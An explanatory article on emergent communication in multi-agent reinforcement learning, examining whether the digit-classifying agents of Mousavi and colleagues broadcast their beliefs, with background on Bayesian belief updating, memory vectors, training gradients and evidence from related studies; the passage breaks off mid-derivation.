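# Do learning agents broadcast their beliefs? Inspecting learned messages with t-SNE and testing what they carry

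## Background: agents that see part of the world and learn to send messages

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and their designer can give them a channel for sending messages to one another. If the agents develop their own code for these messages during training, researchers call this emergent communication. In *Multi-Agent Image Classification via Reinforcement Learning*, Mousavi, Nazari and colleagues (2019) trained such agents to identify a handwritten digit from small patches of the image. They plotted the agents' messages in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tends to keep nearby points close together, and concluded that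 the agents broadcast their beliefs. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what a belief is and on what a learned message can contain.

### One world state, several partial views

The usual model of a cooperative team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, which Amato (2024) describes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At every moment the environment is in some world state, which no agent sees directly. Each agent receives an observation that depends on the world state but is not enough to identify it. All agents then act at once, each relying only on its own history of observations and actions, and the team receives a single reward. Because the agents share this reward, none of them gains by misleading a teammate.

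Memory is valuable to an agent that sees only part of its world, even when it acts alone. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in a large office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction. If the robot acts only on its latest observation, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. To tell these places apart, it has to remember where it has been and what it has done.

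When there are several agents, communication is another remedy for partial observation, because a teammate may see what an agent cannot. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents have an incentive to communicate only when several agents and partial observation occur together. That is slightly too strong, since agents who all see everything might still want to agree on who goes through a door first. But the claim seems right for communication about the world state.

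Amato reports a theoretical result that if communication is instant, noiseless and carries no penalty, it is optimal for every agent to send its raw observations at every step. The team then acts like a single agent that sees everything its members see. This policy doesn't involve sharing beliefs, so we can't presume in general that well-trained agents will exchange them. But sharing everything is usually intractable, and practical methods differ in what agents send, when, and to whom. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared 29 publications and found no method that was best for every problem.

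### Belief and Bayes' rule

In this literature, a belief is a probability distribution over world states, given everything an agent has observed and received. Kaelbling and colleagues consider a simpler definition, the single most probable world state, but reject it because an agent also needs to account for its own uncertainty. A robot that is probably on the fourth floor but might be on the seventh may benefit from looking for a sign on the wall before going further.

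Bayes' rule turns observations into beliefs. Suppose that a parcel lies in room A or room B, with even odds, and that an agent has a sensor which names the correct room 80% of the time, whichever room that is. The sensor names A. It would do so 80% of the time if the parcel were in A and 20% of the time if it were in B, which is a ratio of four to one. The rule multiplies the old odds by this ratio:

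$$\frac{P(A \mid o)}{P(B \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid A)}{P(o \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{1}{1} = 4$$

Even odds have become 4 to 1, so the agent's belief is now 80% for A and 20% for B.

The two 80% figures here are easy to confuse. One describes the sensor, and statisticians call it a likelihood, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* calls unfortunate. The other describes the belief, and it matches the first only because the odds started even. If the parcel had been nine times more likely to be in B at the outset, the same reading would have left the odds at 4 to 9, or about 31% for A. Two agents with identical readings can therefore hold different beliefs, so a message that reports a reading differs from one that reports a belief.

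If a teammate with an equally good sensor reports that it also reads A, the odds rise from 4 to 1 up to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the teammate's sensor had read B, the odds would have returned to even. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the two sensors err independently. If the teammate is just repeating what it heard from the first agent, the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

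When the world changes, or the agent moves through it, the update has to allow for that as well. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. An agent stands somewhere in a row of four squares. The third is the goal and is recognizable; the other three look alike, and the agent starts with one chance in three on each of them. A move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes west, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. The agent moves east and does not see the goal. This counts against its having started in the second square, since from there it would probably have reached the goal. Its belief over the four squares becomes (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45), and after another move east with no goal in sight it is (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74). The general rule for a new belief $b'$ after action $a$ and observation $o$ is

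$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}$$

where $T$ is the probability that the action takes world state $s$ to $s'$, $O$ is the probability of the observation once there, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. If the world state never changes, as with the digit in an image, the sum simply returns the old belief and the rule reduces to the multiplication in the parcel example.

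A belief computed this way is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the agent's past would improve its estimate of the present world state. The agent can update its belief on a received message just as it does on an observation, but the message's likelihood depends on how the sender chooses its messages. The receiver can therefore use the message properly only if it has, in effect, learned the sender's code.

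Agents trained by reinforcement learning seldom carry out this calculation. It requires a model of how the world changes ($T$) and how it produces observations ($O$). Amato notes that most methods for training cooperative teams learn no such model. Any beliefs these agents have must therefore be implicit in something else.

### The memory vector

The obvious candidate is the memory of a recurrent neural network, a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. This list is the memory vector. At step $t$ the network computes

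$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ contains the newest observation, often the agent's last action, and any messages that have arrived, and where training adjusts the function $u$. In an agent that communicates, a few further layers, the message head, turn the memory vector into a message.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out that a belief obeys an equation of the same form as a recurrent network's memory: the new belief is a function of the old one, the last action and the latest observation. A belief is also all that an agent needs from its past to act well, so a network might plausibly learn something like Bayes' rule without being programmed to. This resemblance is a reason to look for beliefs in memory vectors, but it does not show that they are there, and no entry of the vector is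 labelled as a probability. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes replacing the "opaque hidden state" of a recurrent network with an explicit estimate and an explicit measure of uncertainty. There would be little point in this if one could read beliefs directly from an ordinary memory vector.

The phrase "hidden state" is ambiguous. Foerster and colleagues write that the state of the environment "is hidden" from the agent, and a few lines later use "hidden state" for the network's internal vector. Lambrechts and colleagues use it for the vector throughout. So "the messages encode the hidden state" could mean that the messages reveal which room the parcel is in, which would be a discovery, or that the network computes its messages from its own memory, which is true by construction. Calling the first the "world state" and the second the "memory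 vector" avoids this ambiguity. The word "belief" can mislead in a similar way. Mousavi and colleagues call one recurrent module of their agents the "belief LSTM" (LSTM, long short-term memory, is a common type of recurrent network), but the name only describes what the designers intended the module to do.

### Symbols, vectors and codes

Messages can be discrete, meaning a symbol or string of symbols from a fixed alphabet, or continuous, meaning a vector of real numbers. Each symbol from an alphabet of 16 can carry at most four bits. A real-valued vector has no such obvious ceiling, although noise on the channel limits what a receiver can recover. Some systems use both. In one of the two methods Foerster and colleagues introduced, agents exchange real numbers during training, and the system rounds these to bits after training.

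According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a continuous channel amounts to one more layer in a single large network that spans all the agents, whereas a discrete channel keeps the agents separate. The type of channel also affects how messages can be inspected. One can list discrete symbols in a table and count when each occurs, but real-valued vectors hardly ever repeat exactly, so researchers use maps and statistics to study them.

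The code agents use to communicate may be designed or learned. If an engineer programs each robot to transmit its coordinates, the documentation can specify what each transmission means. Lazaridou and Baroni report that multi-agent work before deep learning generally used hard-coded communication of this kind. In a learned code, the symbols start out meaningless and acquire any use they have through the agents' attempts to earn reward. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) define the subject of *Emergent Language*, their survey of 181 publications, as communication that develops through interaction without explicit programming.

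Foerster and colleagues gave their agents a riddle that shows how a learned code can work. Each day a warden picks one prisoner at random from the separate cells and takes him to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner may switch the bulb on or off, and may also announce that every prisoner has now visited the room. They all go free if he is right and die if he is wrong. The bulb is a one-bit channel. With three prisoners, the agents learned an optimal strategy, and the researchers recovered the code by sampling 1,000 episodes and fitting a decision tree. From the third day on, a visitor could tell from the position of the switch whether one prisoner or two had been there before him. No prisoner observes that number directly, so the agents were using the bit to encode a fact about the world state that they had worked out jointly.

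### Why people want to read the messages, and why they cannot look them up

Debugging is the most practical reason to inspect the messages. When a team gives a wrong answer, it may be that no agent saw the decisive evidence, that one saw it but didn't pass it on, or that the receiver got the message but didn't use it. These faults need different repairs, and the team's score can't be used to tell them apart. Someone deciding whether to trust a confident answer would also like to know whether it rests on several independent observations or on one agent's guess that the others repeated back to it. And anyone monitoring the agents needs some idea of what they tell each other to notice when they coordinate on something other than their task. Peters and colleagues expect that communication closer to natural language would make agents easier to understand, but they add that merely encouraging agents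 to communicate will not produce it.

A learned code has no dictionary. The reward depends on how the task turns out, so any code that serves the task will do. In the riddle, swapping the meanings of "on" and "off" would have worked equally well, so a second training run might produce the opposite convention. Lazaridou and Baroni compare the analyst's position to linguistic fieldwork among aliens. The analyst does not know where a "word" begins or ends, and the agents may not use a symbol consistently across contexts. The information may not even be in the symbols. In some studies, agents learned to convey it by the number of turns they took before ending the exchange.

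Guessing what messages mean from the task is risky too. Lazaridou and Baroni recount an experiment by Bouchacourt and Baroni in which a sender saw two photographs of objects and had to tell a receiver which one was the target. The objects came from about 500 categories. When the experimenters replaced the photographs with blobs of random noise, the agents did nearly as well. They were probably using their symbols to compare shallow visual properties of the two images, though a reader who knew only the task could easily have supposed that the symbols named the objects.

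We can still measure how much a message reveals without translating it. Ghahramani (2000), in *Information Theory*, imagines a dinner guest who has forgotten which of 32 apartments his friend lives in. A neighbour tells him that the apartment is on the top floor, which leaves eight. The number of possibilities has halved twice, so the guest has received two bits. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The parcel's location starts with one bit of uncertainty, and the 80% sensor removes about 0.28 bits. Mutual information does not depend on which symbols are used, so swapping "on" and "off" would not change it.

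But mutual information with the world state does not by itself show that a message carries a belief. The sensor's reading carries 0.28 bits about the parcel, and so does the belief an agent forms by starting from even odds and updating on that reading. An agent that sent its raw reading would therefore score the same as one that sent its belief. For any team that has learned its own code, it remains an open question whether the messages carry beliefs and how one could tell.

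## The digit experiment: agents that share what they have seen

The system that Mousavi and colleagues built at Lehigh University suits that question because its world state is simple. It is a single digit from 0 to 9 that stays the same throughout an episode. The group presented the work at IROS, a robotics conference, and had flying robots with cameras in mind as a later application. Their experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels.

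An agent sees only a square patch of the image, from 2×2 pixels in the hardest setting to 8×8 in the easiest. It can move the patch, but a few moves are often not enough to identify the digit. *A Layered Architecture for Active Perception* (Mousavi, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with a single agent, shows a run in which the agent misread a 4, probably because it had never uncovered the top of the digit. A teammate that had seen the top could have helped.

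The agents all run the same network with the same parameters, so they differ only in where they are and what they have seen and received. They start from fixed positions and always have access to their own coordinates. At every step, each agent looks at its patch, reads the messages sent to it, composes a new message and moves a fixed number of pixels up, down, left or right. If a move would take it off the image, it stays put. After $T$ steps, the team predicts the digit.

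### One time step

At each time step $t$, agent $i$ begins by passing its patch through two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the pixels to pick out local features such as edges, and then through one ordinary layer. The output is 64 numbers, $b_i(t)$.

The agent then takes in the messages that its neighbours composed one step earlier. Each message $m_j(t)$ consists of 12 numbers. A further layer, $d$, expands it to 64 numbers, which the authors call decoding, and the agent averages the results:

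$$\bar d_i(t) = \frac{1}{\Delta_i}\sum_{j \to i} d\big(m_j(t)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the number of neighbours that agent $i$ hears from. In a team of two, the average is the partner's decoded message. In a larger team, the receiver cannot tell who sent what unless the messages themselves make that clear. All messages start as zeros, so this part of the input contains no information in the first step.

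The agent encodes its coordinates as another 64 numbers, $\lambda_i(t)$, because the same stroke can mean different things at the left and right edges of the image. It joins the three lists into one input of 192 numbers, $u_i(t)$, and feeds it to two separate recurrent networks.

One of these is the belief LSTM. The memory vector of an LSTM has two parts, here of 64 numbers each: a store $c$, and an output $h$ that the network computes from the store at every step. (The authors use the standard names, "cell state" and "hidden state".) The belief LSTM updates both parts, and the message head, which has two layers, computes the next message from $h$:

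$$\big(h_i(t{+}1),\, c_i(t{+}1)\big) = f\big(h_i(t),\, c_i(t),\, u_i(t)\big), \qquad m_i(t{+}1) = m\big(h_i(t{+}1)\big)$$

The agent sends the same message to all its neighbours, so it cannot tailor the message to a particular receiver. The twelve numbers in the message are enough to hold a probability for each of the ten digits, but the design does not require them to be probabilities. They can be negative, and they need not sum to one.

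The other recurrent network is the decision LSTM. It receives the same 192 numbers but keeps its own memory and does not affect the message its agent is sending. Two layers turn its output into probabilities for the four directions. The agent samples a direction from these probabilities and moves, which ends the step.

Each message arrives one step after its sender composes it, so messages from the last step of an episode have no effect. In a one-step episode, no message has any effect. For rebuilding the system, the pseudo-code in Mousavi and colleagues' earlier technical report is more reliable than the later version, which has an index error that makes it look as if each agent decodes its own outgoing message.

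### One answer from several agents

At the end of the episode, each agent computes ten raw scores, one for each digit. It computes them from $c$, whereas the message head reads $h$, so the message and the prediction come from different parts of the same memory vector. The team then averages the scores $q_i$ of its $N$ agents:

$$\bar q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i$$

The agents can compute the team averages without a central computer by running a consensus procedure, in which they repeatedly combine their numbers with their neighbours' until all hold the same averages. This works if messages can get from any agent to any other, directly or through intermediaries. A softmax function then turns the ten averages into positive numbers that sum to one, and the digit with the largest number is the team's answer.

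This averaging is already a way of pooling beliefs. Suppose that applying softmax to an agent's own scores gives its belief, with probability $p_i(k)$ for digit $k$. Softmax exponentiates the scores, and adding exponents multiplies the numbers, so the team's final probability for digit $k$ is

$$\bar p(k) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i(k)^{1/N}$$

In the parcel example, Bayes' rule also multiplied the odds, but without the exponent. The exponent lowers the team's confidence without changing the ranking of the digits. With averaging, the two agents in the parcel example would have ended at 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, but they would still have chosen room A. So agents that never sent a message during the episode could still combine much of what they had learned by averaging their scores at the end.

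### A reward that depends on the network

The reward measures how close the team's prediction comes to the truth. The truth is a list $e_j$ with a one for the correct digit $j$ and zeros for the rest, and the reward is minus a loss:

$$r = -\,\ell(\bar q - e_j)$$

For $\ell$, the paper suggests the $L_2$ norm, the ordinary distance between two points. If the team's prediction were 0.7 for the right digit and 0.3 for one wrong digit, the distance would be $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.42$ and the reward $-0.42$. A perfect prediction would give a reward of zero.

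In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, and the agent's parameters affect it only through the agent's actions. Here the reward also depends directly on the network's output. Two teams with different parameters could see the same patches and make the same moves, yet earn different rewards because they interpreted the patches differently. The usual derivation of the learning rule omits this direct dependence, so Mousavi and colleagues extend the derivation to include it.

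Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning all the moves that the agents make in one run on a given image, and let $P_\tau$ be its probability. If $\Theta$ stands for all the trainable parameters, the aim is to maximize the expected reward

$$J(\Theta) = \sum_\tau P_\tau\, r_\tau$$

Both factors depend on $\Theta$, so the product rule gives two terms for the gradient, the list of slopes along which training adjusts the parameters:

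$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau \big( r_\tau \nabla P_\tau + P_\tau \nabla r_\tau \big)$$

Nobody can compute this sum in full. Two agents making seven moves each have $4^{14}$ possible trajectories, about 268 million, for a single image. But since $\nabla P_\tau = P_\tau \nabla \log P_\tau$, every term in the sum can carry the factor $P_\tau$, which makes the sum an average over trajectories:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_\tau \nabla \log P_\tau + \nabla r_\tau \,\big]$$

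A program can estimate an average by running the agents repeatedly. Mousavi and colleagues used between 10 and 40 runs for each estimate in their experiments.

The part with the logarithm is called the REINFORCE term, after the classic algorithm that uses it alone. It changes the probabilities of moves according to the rewards that followed them, without requiring a model of how a move led to a reward. However, its estimates are noisy. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, left earns $-0.2$ and right earns $-0.6$, and one parameter sets the log-odds of going left. A run to the left contributes $0.5 \times (-0.2) = -0.1$ to the estimated slope, and a run to the right contributes $-0.5 \times (-0.6) = +0.3$. The average is $+0.1$, which correctly makes left more likely, but any single run to the left pushes the parameter the wrong way, so the estimate needs many runs.

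The remaining part, $\nabla r_\tau$, is the direct term. It measures how the reward would change if the parameters changed slightly while the moves stayed fixed. The same calculation trains an ordinary image classifier on labelled examples.

In practice, a machine-learning library will compute both terms if it differentiates the following quantity, where $k$ counts the $N_r$ sampled runs:

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{k=1}^{N_r}\Big( \log p^{(k)}\, r_d^{(k)} + r^{(k)} \Big)$$

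The reward $r_d^{(k)}$ has the same value as $r^{(k)}$ but is detached, so the library treats it as a constant. Otherwise, the product rule would add a term, $\log p^{(k)} \nabla r^{(k)}$, that does not belong in the gradient.

### How error reaches the sender

The direct term is also what lets error flow back through the messages. The team's error depends on the receiver's final memory vector. That depends on the messages the receiver decoded along the way, each of which depends on the sender's memory vector and so on the patches the sender had seen. Every link in this chain is a smooth function, apart from a few kinks that cause no trouble in practice. With the moves held fixed, the chain rule gives the slope of the reward with respect to a message:

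$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial m_j(t)} = \sum_{i\,:\,j \to i} \frac{1}{\Delta_i} \left( \frac{\partial d(m_j(t))}{\partial m_j(t)} \right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial r}{\partial \bar d_i(t)}$$

The result is a list of twelve slopes, one for each number in the message. If a slightly higher fifth number would have brought the receiver closer to the right digit, training adjusts the sender to make that number higher in similar situations. The sender doesn't have to try random messages until one helps, an advantage Foerster and colleagues had already pointed out for their own differentiable channel.

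An agent cannot learn its moves in this way because they are discrete. A small change in the parameters either leaves a move the same or changes it outright, for example from left to up. This is why the REINFORCE term is kept alongside the direct one.

During training, the whole team must run in a single program so that error can pass from receiver to sender. After training, the agents can run separately and exchange only their 12-number messages and, at the end, their scores.

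### Training in two stages

Mousavi and colleagues usually trained the network in two stages. For the first 30 epochs, or passes through the training images, the agents moved at random while the rest of the network learned to process patches, send and decode messages, and predict digits. The researchers then froze those parts and trained only the module that chooses moves for another 20 epochs.

This schedule separates the two terms of the gradient. During a random walk, the probability of a trajectory does not depend on the parameters, so the REINFORCE term disappears. Mousavi and colleagues make this point in the single-agent paper, which also begins with random movement. In the second stage, the direct term disappears instead. The decision LSTM affects only the moves, so changing the LSTM cannot change the reward when the moves are held fixed.

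The agents therefore learn what to send before they learn where to move. The first stage trains the messages only to make the final prediction more accurate, and training never adjusts them to help a teammate choose where to go. The decision LSTM later learns to use whatever the messages already contain. If the whole network had been trained together, the REINFORCE term would also have reached the message head through the receiver's decision LSTM, and the messages might have come to include hints about movement.

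Mousavi and colleagues report that training everything together generally produced larger test errors, and suggest that a long period of random exploration makes the network less likely to get stuck in a poor solution. A later system from the same university, described in *Distributed Map Classification using Local Observations* (Liu, Amini and colleagues, 2020), used a different order. Its robots first learned to classify images alone and only then began learning to communicate. Their accuracy dropped when communication began because they had to learn it from scratch.

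### How accurate the team became

Mousavi and colleagues ran several experiments with different settings.

| What they varied | Agents | Patch width (pixels) | Steps | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size and episode length | 2 | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 | Up to 97.75% of test images correct |
| Learned movement, random movement, or one central classifier | 2 | 2 | 4 | Lowest error with learned movement |
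| Messages or no messages | 2 | 4 | 6 | Lower error with messages |
| Team size | 2, 4 or 6 | 4 | 4 | Lower error in larger teams |

Two agents with patches of only 2×2 pixels classified 88% of the test images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Even in the longest episodes, of nine steps, two such agents can see at most 72 of the image's 784 pixels. Accuracy rose as high as 97.75% with larger patches or longer exchanges, but in the easiest settings the agents hardly have a partial view any more. Two agents with 8×8 patches take in 1,152 pixels over nine steps, counting repeats, which is more than the image contains. The charts show average maximum test accuracy. If that means the best moment in each training run, as it seems to, the figures slightly overstate how well the agents do.

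With 4×4 patches and seven steps, the 20 epochs of movement training cut the test error by more than 70%. This is a relative reduction; a drop from 10% to 3%, for example, is a 70% cut. The researchers had frozen everything else, so the improvement must have come from learning where to look, not from more practice at reading patches.

The comparison with a central classifier also mainly reflects how the agents moved. The researchers pasted the patches that randomly wandering agents had seen into one mostly blank image and gave it to a single network. Agents that had learned where to move did better than this network. Mousavi and colleagues attribute this to the random walks, which missed the most useful parts of the image. The result does not show that exchanging messages is better than putting all the patches in one place.

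Larger teams made fewer errors, but they also saw more of the image. In four steps, two agents with 4×4 patches see up to 128 pixels, while six agents see up to 384.

High accuracy on MNIST is not in itself evidence of informative messages, because a single agent can also do well. The single agent in the follow-up paper reached 94.61% with 6×6 patches and 20 steps. In Liu and colleagues' system, where each patch covered about 2% of a digit image, one robot scored 91.27%, five scored 94.98% and ten scored 98.31%. A network that saw the whole image scored 99.33%. These systems differ from the 2019 one in too many ways for an exact comparison.

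### What the messages added

The most direct test of the messages compared two agents that exchanged them with two that did not. The error was lower with messages, but the paper shows this only in a plot and doesn't give a number for the difference. The agents in the "no communication" condition still averaged their scores at the end, so the experiment measures how much messages add to this averaging, which can already combine independent evidence well.

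Messages might improve on the vote in at least two ways. First, they might help an agent interpret its own patch in light of what its teammate has seen. The patches come from the same handwriting, so the agents' evidence isn't fully independent. If the writing slants, every stroke in the image shifts, and an agent that learned of the slant in time could read its patch differently. Averaging the scores afterwards cannot do this. Second, messages might help an agent avoid places its teammate has already examined. Only the first could have any effect while the agents were moving at random, so a comparison at the end of the random-walk stage would help to separate the two, but Mousavi and colleagues do not report one.

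The 2019 paper reports that its system tolerates some changes after training. A network trained for short episodes still predicted well in longer ones, and one trained with three agents gave acceptable results with two or four. The paper omits the numbers for lack of space. Liu and colleagues, however, write that the system learned to communicate over a fixed set of links, and that it loses accuracy and needs more training if the links change. In their own tests on satellite maps partly covered by cloud, they trained a network with five robots that all communicated with one another. It was right 95.60% of the time with five robots, 93.21% with ten and 63.36% with eighty. So a code learned by one team may still work in a slightly larger team but fail in a much larger one.

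### Rebuilding the system

Samuel Berrien has published an open-source implementation, and *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) describes a team of nine agents based on it. Each agent sees a 5×5 patch, moves five pixels at a time and hears from all eight others, and an episode lasts five steps. The design matches the original in most respects: each agent has two independent LSTMs that take the same three-part input, each predicts from its final cell state, and the team averages the agents' raw scores.

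However, the belief LSTM in the 2022 version has 128 numbers instead of 64, and a message has 32 instead of 12. The 2022 team also applied softmax to the averaged scores before computing the reward, a step that does not appear in the original formula. This version is similar to the 2019 system, but maps of their messages may look different.

### The map of the messages

To see how the trained agents expressed the "shared memory" of an episode, Mousavi and colleagues simulated 500 trajectories of nine steps each and recorded every agent's message at every step, from $t=0$ to $t=8$. They used t-SNE to plot each 12-number message as a point in the plane, and coloured the point by the true digit in the image. They do not state how many agents took part or how large the patches were.

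They published two of these maps, for $t=0$ and $t=6$. In the pseudo-code, every message at time zero is a list of zeros, so a map of those messages would show no structure. The labels on the maps probably count passes through the main loop instead, which would also explain why the last of the nine steps is $t=8$. If so, an agent at $t=0$ has seen one patch and received no information from other agents. By $t=6$ it has seen seven patches and received six rounds of messages.

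At $t=0$, the authors find no meaningful pattern in the colours. At $t=6$, the digits are "clearly clustered in their own groups". They say this happens because the agents form an internal belief about the digit as they move and communicate, and their messages come to reflect it. They conclude that the agents have "learned to broadcast their beliefs about the true labels" to their neighbours.

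## Why training can put beliefs into messages

The training in the digit experiment rewarded the agents for a good final answer, not for forming beliefs or sending them. Still, there is a mathematical reason to expect belief-like content in an agent's memory. Whether that content also reaches the messages depends on how training shapes them, which varies greatly between methods.

### Why a belief is all an agent needs from its past

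An agent's history, $\eta$, is everything it has observed, received and done so far. The Q-function, $Q(\eta, a)$, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ after this history and acts optimally from then on. An agent that knew its Q-function could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest value.

What happens next depends on the present world state and on later actions, and the belief is a sufficient statistic for the present world state. If $b_\eta$ is the belief that history $\eta$ leads to, there is therefore a function $\tilde Q$ such that

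$$Q(\eta, a) = \tilde Q(b_\eta, a)$$

When two histories lead to the same belief, the best action is the same. In the parcel example, an agent is back at even odds whether its sensor indicates A and then B or B and then A, so a network can treat the two histories alike without performing any worse.

But it would also be enough for the network to store every reading, or only the number of A readings minus the number of B readings. If this difference is $n$, the odds are $4^n$ to 1, so the difference and the belief contain the same information in different forms. Even a network that tracks its belief perfectly may therefore contain nothing that looks like a probability.

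An agent also may not need to compute a full belief, depending on what its network has to output. Suppose opening the right room earns a reward of 1 and opening the wrong one earns 0. The Q-value of opening room A is then the probability that the parcel is there, so a network that learns accurate Q-values has to compute the belief. A network that learns only which room to open has to determine which room is more likely to hold the parcel, but not how much more likely.

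If the network outputs a prediction, as in the digit task, the scoring rule affects whether that prediction matches the agent's belief. When the penalty is the squared distance between the prediction and the truth, the best prediction is the belief itself. Mousavi and colleagues suggest the plain distance, which encourages overconfidence. An agent that is 70% sure of one digit and 30% sure of another can expect a distance of 0.42 if it predicts the likelier digit with certainty, and 0.59 if it reports 70% and 30%. The agent can still use its belief before the end of the episode, because the strength of the evidence so far determines how much the next patch should change its answer.

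### Evidence from memory vectors

Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks that learn Q-functions also learn to track beliefs. They trained single agents, which sent no messages, with five types of recurrent network. Their simplest task was the T-Maze, a corridor 50 squares long that ends in a junction. The agent's first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down from the junction, and the agent has to remember this until it gets there. It receives a reward of 4 for reaching the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall.

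The researchers knew the rules of the maze, so they could compute the correct belief at every step with Bayes' rule. They then estimated the mutual information between this belief and the memory vector using another neural network, which in effect learns to tell matching pairs of vector and belief from mismatched ones.

An agent that acts optimally in this maze passes through 102 world states equally often, so the mutual information can be at most $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Mutual information and reward rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

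These figures are less conclusive than they look. The 102 world states combine 51 agent positions with two treasure locations, so about 5.67 of the 6.67 bits concern the agent's position and only one concerns the treasure. In this maze, an agent that remembers its first observation and counts its steps also always knows the world state, so information about its belief is just information about the world state.

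A second version of the maze is a better test, because 30% of the agent's moves go in a random direction and its belief is often uncertain. Mutual information again rose with reward, and the best policies had at least 4.5 bits, but the correlation was lower, at 0.55. It was between 0.53 and 0.60 in the three other tasks: a longer maze and two mountain walks in which the agent sensed only its approximate altitude. Both mutual information and reward tend to rise during training, so their correlation does not show that one causes the other.

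The most informative experiment added variables that drifted at random and were irrelevant to the reward. The agent received noisy observations of them. During training, the memory vector gained information about the useful variables and lost information about the useless ones, and this continued long after the agent had begun to act optimally. But with four useless variables in the maze, the memory vector still held more bits about them than about the useful ones, because there was much more to know about them.

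The content of a memory vector depends on what the task rewards. If several world states require the same behaviour, training does little to make the network distinguish between them. The content also depends on the type of network. In the mazes, LSTMs earned low rewards and held less information about the belief than the other types. The digit agents also use LSTMs, but they have to remember for at most nine steps.

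Pritz and Leung (2025) are more sceptical. In *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, they argue that reward is a poor signal for learning world states, and that memories trained on reward alone include "no notion of uncertainty". Their method first trains a separate model to infer a distribution over world states from an agent's history, using recorded episodes in which the true state is known. Reinforcement learning begins only after that. The claim about uncertainty seems too strong given the random maze result, although a high mutual information could come mostly from the most likely state and reflect little of the agent's confidence. Either way, the separate training may still be useful, because a network that learns a belief from reward may learn it slowly or incompletely.

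### Adding up evidence

A network that nobody has taught Bayes' rule may still be able to track a belief, because in some environments the calculation is very simple. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows when a linear memory can do it exactly. A linear memory multiplies its old contents by a matrix and adds a term for the new input.

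Let $w_k$ be a list with one number for each world state, such that applying softmax to the list gives the belief after step $k$. In terms of these numbers, Bayes' rule becomes

$$w_k = \log\big(T \exp(w_{k-1})\big) + \log P(o_k \mid s)$$

where $T$ is the matrix of probabilities with which each world state leads to each other one, and the last term is a list of the log-likelihoods of the new observation, one for each state $s$. The denominator of Bayes' rule is missing because softmax takes care of it. If the world state never changes, $T$ has no effect, the logarithm undoes the exponential, and the rule is plain addition:

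$$w_k = w_{k-1} + \log P(o_k \mid s)$$

In the parcel example, every reading of A widens the gap between the two numbers by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The rule stays linear if the world state changes in a fully predictable way and no two states lead to the same one, because $T$ then only reorders the list. If some states merge, the memory also needs a few of the most recent observations as input. Most of the difficulty is in turning an observation into log-likelihoods, which an ordinary network can do before passing the result to the memory.

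The digit in an image never changes, so ten running totals, one for each possible digit, would be enough to track beliefs about it. An LSTM can keep such totals because it updates its memory partly by addition. But the result assumes that each observation depends only on the current world state, and patches of one image also depend on the handwriting they share. For the result to apply exactly, the world state would have to include the handwriting as well as the digit.

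When the world state is nearly predictable, a linear memory can do well by gradually discounting old evidence. Its long-run error rate in identifying the state shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ sets how often the state changes unexpectedly. The exact Bayesian calculation improves on this by at most a constant factor. The guarantee covers only the choice of the most likely state, so the confidence attached to that choice may be wrong even when the choice is right.

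Zhao and colleagues also trained agents in a small game on a ring of 12 positions, where an agent must infer its location from noisy beacons. Agents that received the exact belief as input performed best. A standard linear memory that learned from scratch needed 256 numbers to match a design based on the theory that used only 12. So even when a network can represent a belief exactly, training may not find the right parameters.

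### Learning from reward, or from the receiver's error

A message can contain no more information than its sender's memory vector and latest observation, and it may contain much less. In 2016, Foerster and colleagues introduced two ways of training messages that differ in what the sender learns from.

In Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), sending a message is one more action. The network estimates a Q-value for each possible message and usually sends the one with the highest value. It learns only from the reward that follows. This makes it hard for a code to get started, as the researchers showed with a small example. A sender sees a random bit $s_1$, and a receiver sees another random bit $s_2$ and chooses an action $a$, which is 1 or 2. The reward is

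$$r = (-1)^{s_1 + s_2 + a}$$

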